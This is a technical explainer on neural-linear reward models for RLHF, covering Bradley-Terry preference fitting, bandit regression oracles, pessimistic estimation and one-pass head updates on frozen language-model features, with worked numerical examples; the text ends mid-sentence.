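# Neural-linear reward models: exact regression on the last layer of a learned network

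## Preference models, regression oracles and the last layer of a network

A reward model gives a numerical score to an action taken in some context, such as a language model's response to a prompt, with higher scores for better actions. Developers fit reward models to human judgements and use the scores to train or steer another system. Most current reward models are neural networks in which many layers turn the prompt and response into a vector, and a last linear layer turns the vector into a score. A neural-linear reward model has the same architecture, but gradient training fits the layers that produce the vector, and an exact linear or logistic regression fits the last layer.

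In symbols,

r(x) = θ · φ(x; W).

Here x is the whole input (prompt and response, or context and action), φ is the feature map, W collects the weights of the layers that compute it, and θ is the head, the weight vector of the final layer. The work is split this way because many algorithms that learn from feedback have theoretical guarantees that assume a regression step finds the best fit to the data. No one can guarantee this for a deep network as a whole, but it is easy to guarantee for the last layer.

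### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Human judgements often arrive as comparisons: an annotator sees two responses and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians first used for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

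Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that only differences matter, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting by maximum likelihood means minimising the logistic loss, which for one comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The loss is 0.127 when the winner's reward is 2 higher than the loser's, 0.693 when the rewards are equal, and 2.127 when the winner's is 2 lower. The default architecture Lambert describes is a language model with a small linear head on its final hidden state, so ordinary practice already uses the form θ · φ but does not fit θ separately and exactly.

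Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the response with the larger sum, and the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian instead, the result is Thurstone's model.

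Sun and colleagues also explain why reward models need features. On a public leaderboard where people vote between chatbots, they count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, which is enough to estimate a separate score for each model. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, far below the order of N log N that separate scores would require. Separate scores also can't be applied to new responses. Springall proposed in 1973 to write the score as a linear function of known covariates, which turns the Bradley-Terry fit into ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two sets of covariates. With φ as the covariates, this is the head of a neural-linear model.

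### What a regression oracle is for

Most algorithms that need a perfect regression step come from the study of contextual bandits. In each of T rounds, a learner sees a context, chooses one of K actions, and observes only that action's reward. Its regret is the total reward it lost compared with always choosing the best action. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

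The learner must generalise from past rewards to new contexts and decide when to try an action that currently looks inferior. Reductions to regression leave the generalisation to a subroutine called a regression oracle, which the analysis assumes returns a best or nearly best fit within a stated class of functions F. The theorem then covers only the choice of when to try apparently inferior actions. This approach is attractive because one proof applies to linear models, trees and any other class with such an oracle.

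SquareCB, from Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, is the standard example for numerical feedback. Their oracle works online. In each round it receives a context and an action, predicts the outcome, and then sees the true one; over T rounds its total squared error may exceed that of the best function in F by at most a known amount, Reg_Sq(T). They state everything in losses, so smaller is better. SquareCB asks the oracle for the predicted loss of every action, finds the action with the lowest prediction, and gives each other action the probability

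1 / (K + γ · gap),

where the gap is how much worse that action's prediction is. The leader gets the remaining probability. With three actions, predicted losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and γ = 20, the probabilities come out at 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09. Close rivals get tried often and poor ones seldom.

The proof rests on an inequality that holds in each round whatever the predictions and the true losses are: the expected regret of the round is at most 2K/γ plus γ/4 times the oracle's expected squared error. Summing over rounds gives 2KT/γ + (γ/4) · Reg_Sq(T), and a γ of about √(KT/Reg_Sq(T)) balances the two terms. In the full theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ,

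regret ≤ 4√(KT · Reg_Sq(T)) + 8√(KT · log(2/δ)).

Foster and Rakhlin need realizability, the assumption that the true loss function belongs to F, to turn a bound on the oracle's regret into a bound on its error against that function.

For linear functions of d features, Reg_Sq(T) is at most d · log(T/d), so the regret bound grows roughly as √(dKT), but its constants are fairly large. With 10 features, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 9,700 after 10,000 rounds, hardly better than the trivial bound of 10,000. After a million rounds it is about 117,000, or 0.12 per round. These theorems are therefore much more useful for understanding growth rates than for predicting performance in a short run.

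Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, carried the idea over to comparisons. In a dueling bandit the learner picks two actions and learns only which one won. Saha and Krishnamurthy describe each context by a preference matrix whose entry for (a, b) is 2·P(a beats b) − 1, so that 0 means an even contest. The oracle predicts this matrix, Ŷ. Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, then looks for a probability distribution p over actions that satisfies, for every action i,

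Σ_b Ŷ[i, b] · p[b] + 2/(γ · p[i]) ≤ 5K/γ.

The sum is the margin by which action i would beat an opponent drawn from p, if the predictions were right. The other term becomes very large when p[i] is tiny, which forces the algorithm to explore every action to some extent. Such a p always exists and can be found by solving a small convex problem. The algorithm draws both duelists independently from p and passes the result of the duel back to the oracle.

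Their theorem bounds a demanding form of regret. In each round, the regret is the average margin by which the best challenger, chosen with full knowledge of the true preferences, would beat the two actions played. The bound is √(5KT · Reg_Sq(T)), as long as T is at least 4K · Reg_Sq(T). The set-up allows cyclic preferences, in which a tends to beat b, b tends to beat c and c tends to beat a. No Bradley-Terry model can produce such a cycle.

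Bradley-Terry with a linear head fits into this scheme as a generalised linear model because it applies a fixed S-shaped function σ to θ · (φ(a) − φ(b)). For that class, Saha and Krishnamurthy list an oracle with Reg_Sq(T) of order d · log T/κ², where κ is the smallest slope the S-shaped function can have on the data. If reward differences never exceed 2, the slope of σ is at least 0.105 and 1/κ² is about 91. If they can reach 5, 1/κ² is over 22,000. The bound grows with the range of reward differences because a comparison that strongly favours one option carries little information about the size of the difference.

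An offline oracle returns the function in F with the smallest total squared error on a stored data set. In *Bypassing the Monster*, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) regard an online oracle as a much stronger assumption, because it must handle any data sequence, even one chosen by an adversary, and efficient versions exist only for particular function classes. Foster and Rakhlin had called the two assumptions incomparable. Simchi-Levi and Xu's algorithm, FALCON, uses nearly the same probability rule as SquareCB but calls an offline oracle only at the start of each epoch. Epochs double in length, so a million rounds need about 20 calls. But FALCON requires contexts drawn independently from one fixed distribution, while SquareCB allows an adversary to choose them. For linear functions the choice of oracle matters little, because good oracles of both kinds are available.

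### Why the whole network cannot serve

When a deep network takes the place of the oracle, training is not guaranteed to reach the minimum of the loss. If the model has a linear head, we can identify exactly where this problem arises.

If the features are fixed, the loss on one comparison is log(1 + e^(−θ·v)), where v is the winner's feature vector minus the loser's. The function log(1 + e^(−z)) is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Since z = θ · v is linear in θ, the loss on each comparison is convex in θ. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the loss over the whole data set is convex in θ and every local minimum is a global one. If W can vary too, z is no longer linear in the unknowns, so this argument no longer applies.

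Even the smallest possible network shows this. Let the reward be θ · w · x, where θ, w and x are scalars, w · x is the feature and θ is the head. Suppose there is one comparison, in which the winner's x exceeds the loser's by 2. The loss is then log(1 + e^(−2θw)).

| θ | w | loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.127 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

The point (0, 0) lies halfway between the other two, so convexity would require a loss there of at most 0.127. The actual loss is more than five times that. Both partial derivatives also vanish at (0, 0), so gradient descent started there never moves, although the loss falls in the direction of either good solution. With w fixed at 1, the loss becomes log(1 + e^(−2θ)), which is convex in θ because its second derivative is positive everywhere. Its values at θ = −1, 0 and 1 are 2.127, 0.693 and 0.127, and the middle value is below the average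 of the outer two, 1.127, as convexity requires.

The example also has two equally good solutions, because flipping the sign of both θ and w changes nothing. Real networks have an enormous number of such symmetries.

Theorists who want to keep the whole network have two ways of handling this. Sun and colleagues call it "unrealistic" to assume that training finds the global minimum, so they include the shortfall as an explicit quantity in their analysis. Their guarantee for a network trained on embeddings holds only if that shortfall is small enough, which can't be checked directly in an ordinary training run.

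The alternative is to make the network so wide that the problem nearly disappears. In the lazy, or neural tangent kernel, regime, the weights of a very wide network stay close to their starting values during training, and the network behaves almost like a fixed linear model. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) build an oracle for SquareCB this way in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*. The network's width must grow polynomially in T, which makes the loss convex up to a negligible error, and they assume that the network's kernel matrix at its starting weights is positive definite. The loss still has no unique minimum, so they add a small random perturbation to the network's predictions to create one. This reduces the oracle's regret from order √T to order log T, and the bandit's from √K · T^(3/4) to √(KT), up to logarithms. The guarantee covers the whole network, but the hidden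 layers barely learn. Neural-linear designs instead let the hidden layers learn without restriction and require a guarantee only for the last layer.

### Fitting the head exactly

With numerical rewards the exact fit is ridge regression, least squares with a penalty on the size of θ. Given feature vectors φ_i and observed rewards y_i, it minimises Σ(θ · φ_i − y_i)² + λ‖θ‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives a system of linear equations with the solution

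θ̂ = V⁻¹b, where V = λI + Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ and b = Σ y_i φ_i.

Each new observation adds one term to V and one to b, so as long as φ stays fixed, the learner can keep these two running totals and discard the raw data.

Comparisons allow no such formula. Setting the gradient of the penalised logistic loss to zero gives

λθ = Σ σ(−θ · v_i) · v_i,

with θ on the left and also inside the sigmoid on the right, and no rearrangement isolates it. For computation this hardly matters. The penalty makes the loss strictly convex, so there is exactly one minimum, and Newton's method closes in on it within a few steps. In the small example above, with w = 1, a penalty of θ²/2 and a start at θ = 0, Newton's method gives 0.5, then 0.5212, then 0.5213, and further steps leave these digits unchanged. (Without the penalty there would be no minimum at all: the one comparison is perfectly consistent with any positive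 θ, and the loss keeps falling as θ grows. Real data sets have the same problem whenever some θ gets every comparison right.) "Exact" logistic regression therefore means exact to whatever tolerance one cares to set.

The missing formula does matter for proofs. Oh, Park and Paik (2025) note in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* that analyses of neural bandits with numerical rewards bound the size of θ̂ directly from the formula θ̂ = V⁻¹b, and that they needed a longer argument to get such a bound with preference feedback.

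### Gram matrix and confidence width

The matrix V in the ridge formula is the Gram matrix. For comparisons, it uses feature differences v_i instead of features: V = λI + Σ v_i v_iᵀ. It records which directions in feature space the learner has explored and how often, but does not include the outcomes of the comparisons.

The confidence width of a vector u measures how poorly the data cover its direction:

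‖u‖_{V⁻¹} = √(uᵀ V⁻¹ u).

Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the learner has made 99 comparisons whose feature difference was (1, 0) and none that involved the other feature. Then V is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the width of (1, 0) is 0.1 and the width of (0, 1) is 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the predicted reward difference along u is at most the width of u times ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V, the distance between the estimate and the true head measured by V. This bound is ten times larger for (0, 1) than for (1, 0), so it is a mistake to treat the estimate as equally reliable in both directions. A bound on ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V, such as the one for maximum likelihood on frozen features, gives an error bar for any pair of responses.

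Bandit algorithms use the width as an exploration bonus, so an action can be chosen for its high estimated reward or for its uncertainty. In one of the rules that Oh and colleagues study, the learner first picks the action with the highest estimated reward. As the opponent, it then picks the action with the highest sum of estimated reward and a multiple of the width of the feature difference between that action and the first.

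When two actions are chosen at once, Oh and colleagues distinguish average regret from weak regret. Average regret is the best available mean reward minus the average of the two chosen actions' mean rewards, and weak regret is the best available mean reward minus that of the better chosen action. If three actions have mean rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, choosing the last two gives an average regret of 0.45 and a weak regret of 0.2. Choosing the best and the worst gives an average regret of 0.35 and a weak regret of 0. Average regret is the better measure when an inferior choice does harm of its own, and Oh and colleagues give clinical trials as an example.

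### What the exact fit costs

Fixing φ and computing an exact fit for θ restores the oracle that the reductions assume, but only for linear functions of the chosen features. Realizability now requires that r = θ · φ for some θ. This is an assumption about the features, whereas realizability seemed mild when F could be any rich class.

An example with three options, x = −1, 0 and 1, shows what can go wrong. The true reward is x² and the only feature is x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each outer option beats the middle one with probability 0.73. Suppose we fit the head to equally many comparisons of each outer option with the middle one. The two sets of comparisons push θ equally in opposite directions, so the unique global minimum is θ = 0 and the fitted model predicts a probability of 0.5 for every comparison. More data or a better optimiser will not fix this, but adding x² as a second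 feature will.

The strength of the linearity assumption depends on whether φ is known. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is linear in a known, fixed φ. For a language model, they take φ to be the pre-trained network without its last layer, so the assumption is a substantive claim about that network and could be false. Oh and colleagues assume only that the reward is linear in some unknown feature map φ*. Taken alone, this assumes almost nothing, since φ* could include the reward itself as a coordinate. The main question is then how close the trained features come to φ*.

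One also cannot simply drop realizability and keep the rest. When the true function is only close to the class, SquareCB still works, with additional regret per round proportional to the misspecification error. But for duels without any realizability, Saha and Krishnamurthy show that the usual proof technique for efficient algorithms fails because it needs accurate regret estimates for all policies. Getting those estimates can force the learner to keep playing a bad action, which makes regret grow in proportion to T. They add that this does not rule out a quite different method.

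Designs differ most in when they let φ change.

- **Frozen features.** The network stops learning before the regression starts. Zhu and colleagues work in this setting, and they say in a footnote that they do so for simplicity of analysis, as OpenAI's InstructGPT could go on training φ during reward learning. The class F never changes here, so the oracle theorems apply as they stand.
- **Features retrained at intervals.** The learner refits the head after every observation or batch but updates W only now and then. Between updates the features are as good as frozen. After each one the old V and b refer to coordinates that no longer exist (representation drift), and the learner must recompute them from stored data or find some approximation.
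- **Features updated continually.** W moves in every round. In the algorithm of Oh and colleagues the network trains on the full history after each comparison, while the Gram matrix keeps every past feature difference as the network computed it at the time. The terms of the sum then come from many slightly different feature maps, and the analysis has to show that they differ by little.

Under the last two schedules, the class of linear functions of φ changes as φ changes. The theorems for SquareCB, FALCON and MinMaxDB compare the oracle with the best function in one fixed class. Fitting the head exactly in every round is therefore not enough to apply them, and a guarantee also requires an argument about how φ changes.

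## Logistic regression on frozen language-model features

With frozen features, learning the reward is a single convex problem. A developer runs every prompt and response through a pre-trained language model once, keeps the last hidden vectors, and then uses only these vectors and the annotators' choices. Zhu and colleagues analysed this design for comparisons collected in advance. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, extended it to comparisons that arrive one at a time. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a learned reward.) An earlier version of their paper circulated as *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*.

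Both analyses assume that the true reward is exactly θ* · φ, that every feature vector has length at most L, and that θ* has length at most B. Rewards therefore lie between −BL and BL and differ by at most 2BL. A policy is a rule that picks a response to each prompt. The goal is to minimise the policy's suboptimality gap, which is the average reward of the best responses minus the average reward of the responses the policy picks.

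### The confidence ellipsoid

Zhu and colleagues fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood and bound its error. They average over the n comparisons where the Gram matrix V takes a sum, but in terms of V their lemma is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ C · √(κ²(d + log(1/δ)) + λB²).

Here d is the number of features, C is a universal constant, and κ depends on the range of the rewards. The heads that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in directions with many comparisons and wide in the others. For a fixed λ, the right-hand side does not depend on n, so more data shrinks the ellipsoid only through V.

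The lemma needs only small changes when annotators rank K responses instead of choosing between two. For InstructGPT, OpenAI split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and minimized the logistic loss over all of them. Zhu and colleagues show that the resulting estimate also converges to θ*, although maximum likelihood on the whole ranking has lower variance when n is large.

### The non-linearity coefficient κ

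Li and colleagues define κ as the reciprocal of the smallest slope that σ can have at any possible reward difference. (Saha and Krishnamurthy use the same letter for the slope itself, so a large κ here corresponds to a small one there.) The slope of σ at z is 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)), and reward differences can reach 2BL, so

κ ≤ 2 + exp(2BL) + exp(−2BL).

This is about 57 at LB = 2 and about 22,000 at LB = 5. Zhu and colleagues print LB instead of 2LB in the exponents of their lemma for pairs. Their theorem for split rankings has 2LB, which is correct because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB.

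If two responses differ in reward by 4, an annotator prefers the worse one in about one comparison in 56. If they differ by 10, this happens in about one in 22,000. So κ is roughly the number of comparisons an annotator must make, at the largest possible reward difference, to prefer the worse response once.

The exponential growth depends partly on which responses are compared. If two good responses are compared only with a much worse one, it takes exponentially many comparisons to find out which of the two is better. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents an online algorithm, SE-POPO, whose sample requirement grows only polynomially with the reward scale because it explores using preferences instead of rewards. This kind of exploration isn't possible when the data set has already been collected.

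### Why a fixed data set calls for pessimism

A good estimate of θ in the V norm can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose there is one prompt with three responses, P, Q and R, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. Each response has its own feature, so θ is a list of three rewards, and B = 2. The data contain 10,000 comparisons of P with Q and a single comparison of R with Q.

With probability 0.27, R wins its one comparison. Maximum likelihood then raises R's estimated reward to about 2.8 above Q's, the most that the limit on the length of θ allows, while correctly estimating P's reward at about 1 above Q's. A greedy policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward, so it picks R, whose true reward is 2 lower than P's. The policy's expected loss is therefore at least 0.54, and even a million more comparisons of P with Q would not reduce it. A learner that could request more labels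 would soon see R lose, but an offline learner cannot collect that evidence.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure occurs in a problem with four actions: the greedy policy's expected gap is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their remedy, pessimistic maximum likelihood, gives each policy π the lowest average reward that any head in the ellipsoid would give it. With β for the radius of the ellipsoid, this score is

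Ĵ(π) = θ̂ · u(π) − β · ‖u(π)‖_{V⁻¹},

where u(π) is the average feature vector of the responses π picks, minus a fixed reference vector v. The learner then chooses the policy with the highest score. In the example, take Q's features as v, a very small λ and β = 5. The width is 0.01 for P and 1 for R, so P scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, Q scores 0, and R scores 2.8 − 5 = −2.2. The policy picks P.

The reference vector v is needed because comparisons give information only about differences between feature vectors. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison between them provides data only along (0, 1), so the width of (1, 1) grows without limit as λ shrinks, even though the data cover the difference between the two actions. Subtracting (1, 0) from (1, 1) solves this by leaving (0, 1), the direction the data cover. As a rule of thumb,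 they suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

To see why pessimism works, write J(π) for the true average reward measured from v, π* for the best policy and π̂ for the pessimistic one. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest score. The last is at most zero whenever θ* lies in the ellipsoid, because the worst-case score then can't exceed the true score. The remaining term, J(π*) − Ĵ(π*), is at most 2β times the width of u(π*). The bound therefore depends on how well the data cover the best policy's responses, and poor coverage of bad responses doesn't weaken it. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Suppose the best policy's width, computed with V averaged over the comparisons, is at most Λ. Then no method can guarantee a gap below the order of Λ√(d/n)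 on every such problem. Pessimistic maximum likelihood attains this order as long as the reward range stays fixed.

The score can be computed because φ is frozen. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward is a full neural network, and that practitioners then rely on heuristics. One of these is the penalty in InstructGPT's training that keeps the policy close to the original model. Zhu and colleagues regard their analysis as a rationale for this penalty.

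Such a penalty may even make explicit pessimism unnecessary. With the usual penalty, the policy maximises reward minus τ times the KL divergence, which measures how far its response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/τ) and rescales, so overestimating a response's reward by a given amount can raise its odds only by a limited factor. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient For RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that acting greedily on the estimates is enough under the KL target, and they trace the result to the structure of the optimal policies. This is consistent with the four-action example, where the policy maximises reward without a KL penalty.

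### Updating the head in one pass

Ridge regression on frozen features needs only two running totals, but exact logistic regression has to go back over every past comparison at each refit. According to Li and colleagues, one refit after t comparisons takes on the order of t log t operations, so refitting after every label takes on the order of T² log T operations for T labels. They replace the refit with a single step whose computation does not grow with t.

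The method relies on an observation from earlier work on logistic bandits that a quadratic function approximates the sum of past losses well near the current estimate. The learner can therefore store the quadratic and discard the comparisons. It keeps a head θ_t and a matrix H_t, which starts at λI. When a comparison arrives with feature difference z_t and outcome y_t (1 if the first response won, 0 otherwise), the learner updates both in four steps.

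1. Compute the gradient of the new loss, g_t = (σ(z_t · θ_t) − y_t) · z_t, which is the prediction error times the feature difference.
2. Form a temporary matrix H̃_t by adding η · σ′(z_t · θ_t) · z_t z_tᵀ to H_t, where σ′ is the slope of σ and η is a step size.
3. Move the head to θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η · H̃_t⁻¹ g_t. If the result is longer than B, replace it with the nearest permitted head, with distance measured by H̃_t.
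4. Add σ′(z_t · θ_{t+1}) · z_t z_tᵀ to H_t to get H_{t+1}. The slope here is the one at the new estimate.

This is a form of online mirror descent, a family of methods in which each step balances the new loss against the distance from the current estimate. It is second-order because it uses the curvature of the losses to measure that distance. H_t is the Gram matrix with each comparison weighted by the slope of σ, so a comparison with a predicted probability near one half gets much more weight than one whose outcome is nearly certain.

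In the one-feature example from the discussion of Newton's method, the exact penalised fit was 0.521. With η = 1 and a start at 0, the one-pass update gives θ = 0.5. If the same comparison is repeated with the same outcome, the update gives 0.709 and the exact fit is 0.741. The one-pass estimate is slightly lower than the exact fit both times, but the learner never has to revisit the first comparison.

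Li and colleagues prove that the approximation does not spoil the guarantee. They set η = ½ log 2 + BL + 1 and λ = 84√2 · η · (dL² + BL³). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true head satisfies

‖θ* − θ_t‖_{H_t} ≤ β_t, where β_t is of order √d · (log(t/δ))²,

at every step t. The order of this radius does not involve κ, whereas the bound for exact maximum likelihood has order κ√d in the V norm. Since every slope is at least 1/κ, the new bound converts to order √(κd) in the V norm, an improvement by a factor of √κ. It would be wrong to conclude that one approximate step is more accurate than an exact fit. The gain comes mostly from measuring the error with a matrix that weights each comparison by its information, and one can analyse an exact fit in the same way.

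### Guarantees for three ways of collecting comparisons

The same update works whether or not the learner controls the data. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. E is the average over prompts x, and H is the final matrix.

| Setting | Source of the comparisons | Choice of responses | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | the learner has no control | pessimistic policy | gap ≤ √d · ‖E φ(x, π*(x))‖_{H⁻¹} |
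| Active | the learner picks prompts and both responses | greedy, after averaging all past heads | gap ≤ d · √(κ/T) |
| Deployment | users supply prompts, the learner picks two responses | one greedy, one with a bonus for width | regret ≤ d · √(κT) |

In the passive setting, Li and colleagues use Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic score with the new matrix and radius, but they drop the reference vector. Their width therefore also includes directions that all responses share, about which comparisons provide no information.

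The active learner requests a label for the prompt and pair of responses whose feature difference has the largest width under H_t⁻¹. The final policy can then be greedy because the labels have gone to the comparisons where the reward estimate was most uncertain. Since no other pair has a larger width at step t, the error in any predicted reward difference is at most β_t times the width of the chosen pair. Each label also shrinks the width in the direction it tests. By a standard result on Gram matrices, the squared widths of the chosen pairs sum to at most order κd log T, so their average width is at most order √(κd/T), up to logarithms. Multiplying by the radius β_t, which is of order √d, gives an error bound of order d√(κ/T). An earlier algorithm based on maximum likelihood has the same bound, but its computation per label grows with the number of labels.

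During deployment, users receive both responses, so Li and colleagues measure the average regret of the two. Their learner picks each pair using the greedy-plus-bonus rule that Oh and colleagues also study. Their regret bound is smaller by a factor of √κ than an earlier bound of order dκ√T.

### The experiment with Llama and Qwen features

Li and colleagues tested the method on last-layer features of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with d = 4,096. Their main data set was a version of UltraFeedback with about 64,000 prompts, each with two responses and a preference label. In the active test, each method could use only 6,400 labels. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out comparisons that the reward model gets right.

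| Method | Llama: accuracy | Llama: time | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, maximum likelihood | 69.51 ± 0.5 | 4,876 s | 67.36 ± 0.5 | 4,653 s |
| Active choice, maximum likelihood | 69.82 ± 0.4 | 4,982 s | 67.25 ± 0.4 | 4,701 s |
| Random choice, one-pass update | 68.97 ± 0.6 | 1,456 s | 66.80 ± 0.5 | 1,312 s |
| Active choice, one-pass update | 70.43 ± 0.3 | 1,489 s | 67.11 ± 0.5 | 1,325 s |

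On Llama features, the one-pass method with active choice has the highest accuracy, 0.61 points above active maximum likelihood, and takes less than a third of the time. The time saving holds on Qwen features, but the accuracy gain disappears. All four Qwen results lie within 0.56 points of each other, and random choice with maximum likelihood has the highest accuracy. These results suggest that the one-pass update is about as accurate as the baseline and more than three times as fast, and they give weak evidence that active choice helps.

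The time saving is measured against a maximum-likelihood baseline fitted by stochastic gradient descent, so the comparison does not show how long an exact fit of the head would take. The feature differences for 6,400 comparisons fill only about 105 megabytes in single precision, and one full Newton step on them needs on the order of 100 billion multiplications, which takes seconds on ordinary hardware. There is little reason to avoid exact regression for a single fit at this scale. The one-pass update is easier to justify when the learner must refit after each of a very large number of labels.

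The program that produced these results also differs from the algorithm in the theorems. Inverting H̃_t from scratch takes order d³ operations, and a formula for matrices that change by one outer product at a time reduces this to order d². Li and colleagues consider even d² too slow for large models and use Hessian-vector products with conjugate gradients. This method solves H̃_t · x = g_t by multiplying the matrix with a series of trial vectors. Each product takes order d operations because it can be computed from derivatives of a loss without forming the matrix. But H̃_t contains the curvature of all past losses, and the implementation replaces it with the curvature of the current loss plus a multiple of the identity matrix that rises over time. This multiple adds the same curvature in every direction, so it can reflect the amount of past data but not where the data lie.

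For a head alone, this sacrifice seems avoidable. With 4,096 features, d² is about 17 million, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiplications to process a single token. The exact update would add almost nothing to the computation needed for the features.

The program also departs from the theory in how it chooses pairs to label. It samples several responses to a prompt and selects the two with the highest and lowest predicted reward, without computing widths. The features of these two responses will often differ a good deal, but the difference need not lie in a direction that the data cover poorly, and the active bound does not apply to pairs chosen this way.

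### Putting the experiment's numbers into the bound

Even if the program had followed the theory exactly, the bound on the gap would be vacuous. With d = 4,096 and T = 6,400, the factor d/√T is 4,096/80, or about 51. If BL = 2, √κ is about 7.5 and the bound is about 385, before constants and logarithms. But all rewards then lie between −2 and 2, so the gap can't exceed 4, even for a policy that picks the worst response to every prompt. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound falls below 4 after about 59 million labels and below 0.1 after about 95 billion.

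The confidence set is just as uninformative. With B = 2 and L = 1, the prescribed λ is about 1.6 million. Each label adds at most 1 to H in any direction, so 6,400 labels change H by less than half a percent. The radius from Li and colleagues' proof is about 20,000 for δ = 0.05, but any two heads of length 2 or less are at most about 5,100 apart in the H norm. The set therefore contains every permitted head.

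The bound is still useful for comparisons. Halving the bound on the gap requires four times as many labels. Doubling the number of features also requires four times as many labels to keep the bound the same. Widening the reward range from BL = 2 to BL = 5 multiplies the required labels by about 390. A developer with few labels therefore has a reason to reduce the number of features. Projecting 4,096 features down to 256 would divide the bound by 16, if the 256 features could still express the reward.

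The argument for asking about the pair with the widest interval doesn't depend on the constants either. Zhu and colleagues suggest the same rule when the only goal is to explore.

The most doubtful number in the calculation is probably d. The proof allows for data lying in any of the 4,096 directions, but Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension. If 50 directions carried nearly all the variation, the relevant ratio might be closer to 50/80 than to 4,096/80, which could explain how 6,400 labels were enough for 70% accuracy. A guarantee would require a proof in which λ and the radius depend on the smaller dimension, since both grow with the full d in the analysis of Li and colleagues.

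## What it costs when frozen features cannot express the reward

The guarantees for frozen features assume that the true reward is exactly θ* · φ. Language models aren't trained to make this true, so it is more realistic to assume that the best linear function of φ is within ε of the true reward on every input. A learner that knew this function could pick the option it scores highest and lose at most 2ε, because the function overrates that option by at most ε and underrates the best one by at most ε. But the learner has to estimate the function from feedback, and in the worst case this multiplies the error by about √d.

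### Why small errors can hide a good action

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved the first result of this kind for problems in which a learner takes H actions in a row. In its hard case, the possible action sequences form a binary tree, and only one leaf gives a reward. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) adapted the argument to bandits, where it is easier to follow.

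Suppose there are k actions, one with reward δ and the rest with reward 0. Each action has a feature vector of length 1, and the inner product of any two different vectors has absolute value at most ε/δ. If action j has the reward, setting θ = δ · φ(j) predicts exactly δ for action j and a value between −ε and ε for every other action. So whichever action has the reward, some linear function of the features has error at most ε. But an unrewarded action returns 0 no matter which other action has the reward, so the learner must try (k + 1)/2 actions on average to find j, as many as it would without features.

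Only d vectors can be exactly orthogonal in d dimensions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with d. Lattimore and colleagues conclude that for some feature maps, a learner that guarantees a reward within δ of the best needs at least

½ · exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²)

queries on average, for any δ above ε. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, the requirement depends very sharply on δ.

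| Guaranteed distance from the best reward | Queries required by the lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 2 × 10⁵⁵ |
| 0.05 | about 390 million |
| 0.1 | about 84 |
| 0.64 | fewer than 1 |

The theorem for sequences becomes a real obstacle only at larger errors. Du and colleagues show that finding a policy within ½ of the best can take on the order of exp(dε²/16) attempts, unless the tree itself is smaller than that. The exponent is only 0.03 at ε = 0.01 but rises to about 10 at ε = 0.2, where the bound is about 28,000 attempts.

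Unhelpful features like those in this construction are common, since random unit vectors in high dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal. A huge k is also realistic, because a language model can produce an enormous number of responses to a prompt. But the reward is unusual, since people rarely consider one response good and all others equally worthless. The lower bound therefore rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that typical preference data are this hard.

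### The √d guarantee

Lattimore and colleagues also prove that a learner can always do about as well as the lower bound allows. The learner queries at most 4d log log d + 16 actions, about 35,000 when d = 4,096, and fits θ by weighted least squares. A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees a choice of actions and weights ρ for which every action has width at most √(2d) under G⁻¹, where G = Σ ρ(a) φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ.

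Let Δ(a) be the true reward of action a minus the value of the best linear function. Without noise, the fitted prediction for an action b differs from that of the best linear function by

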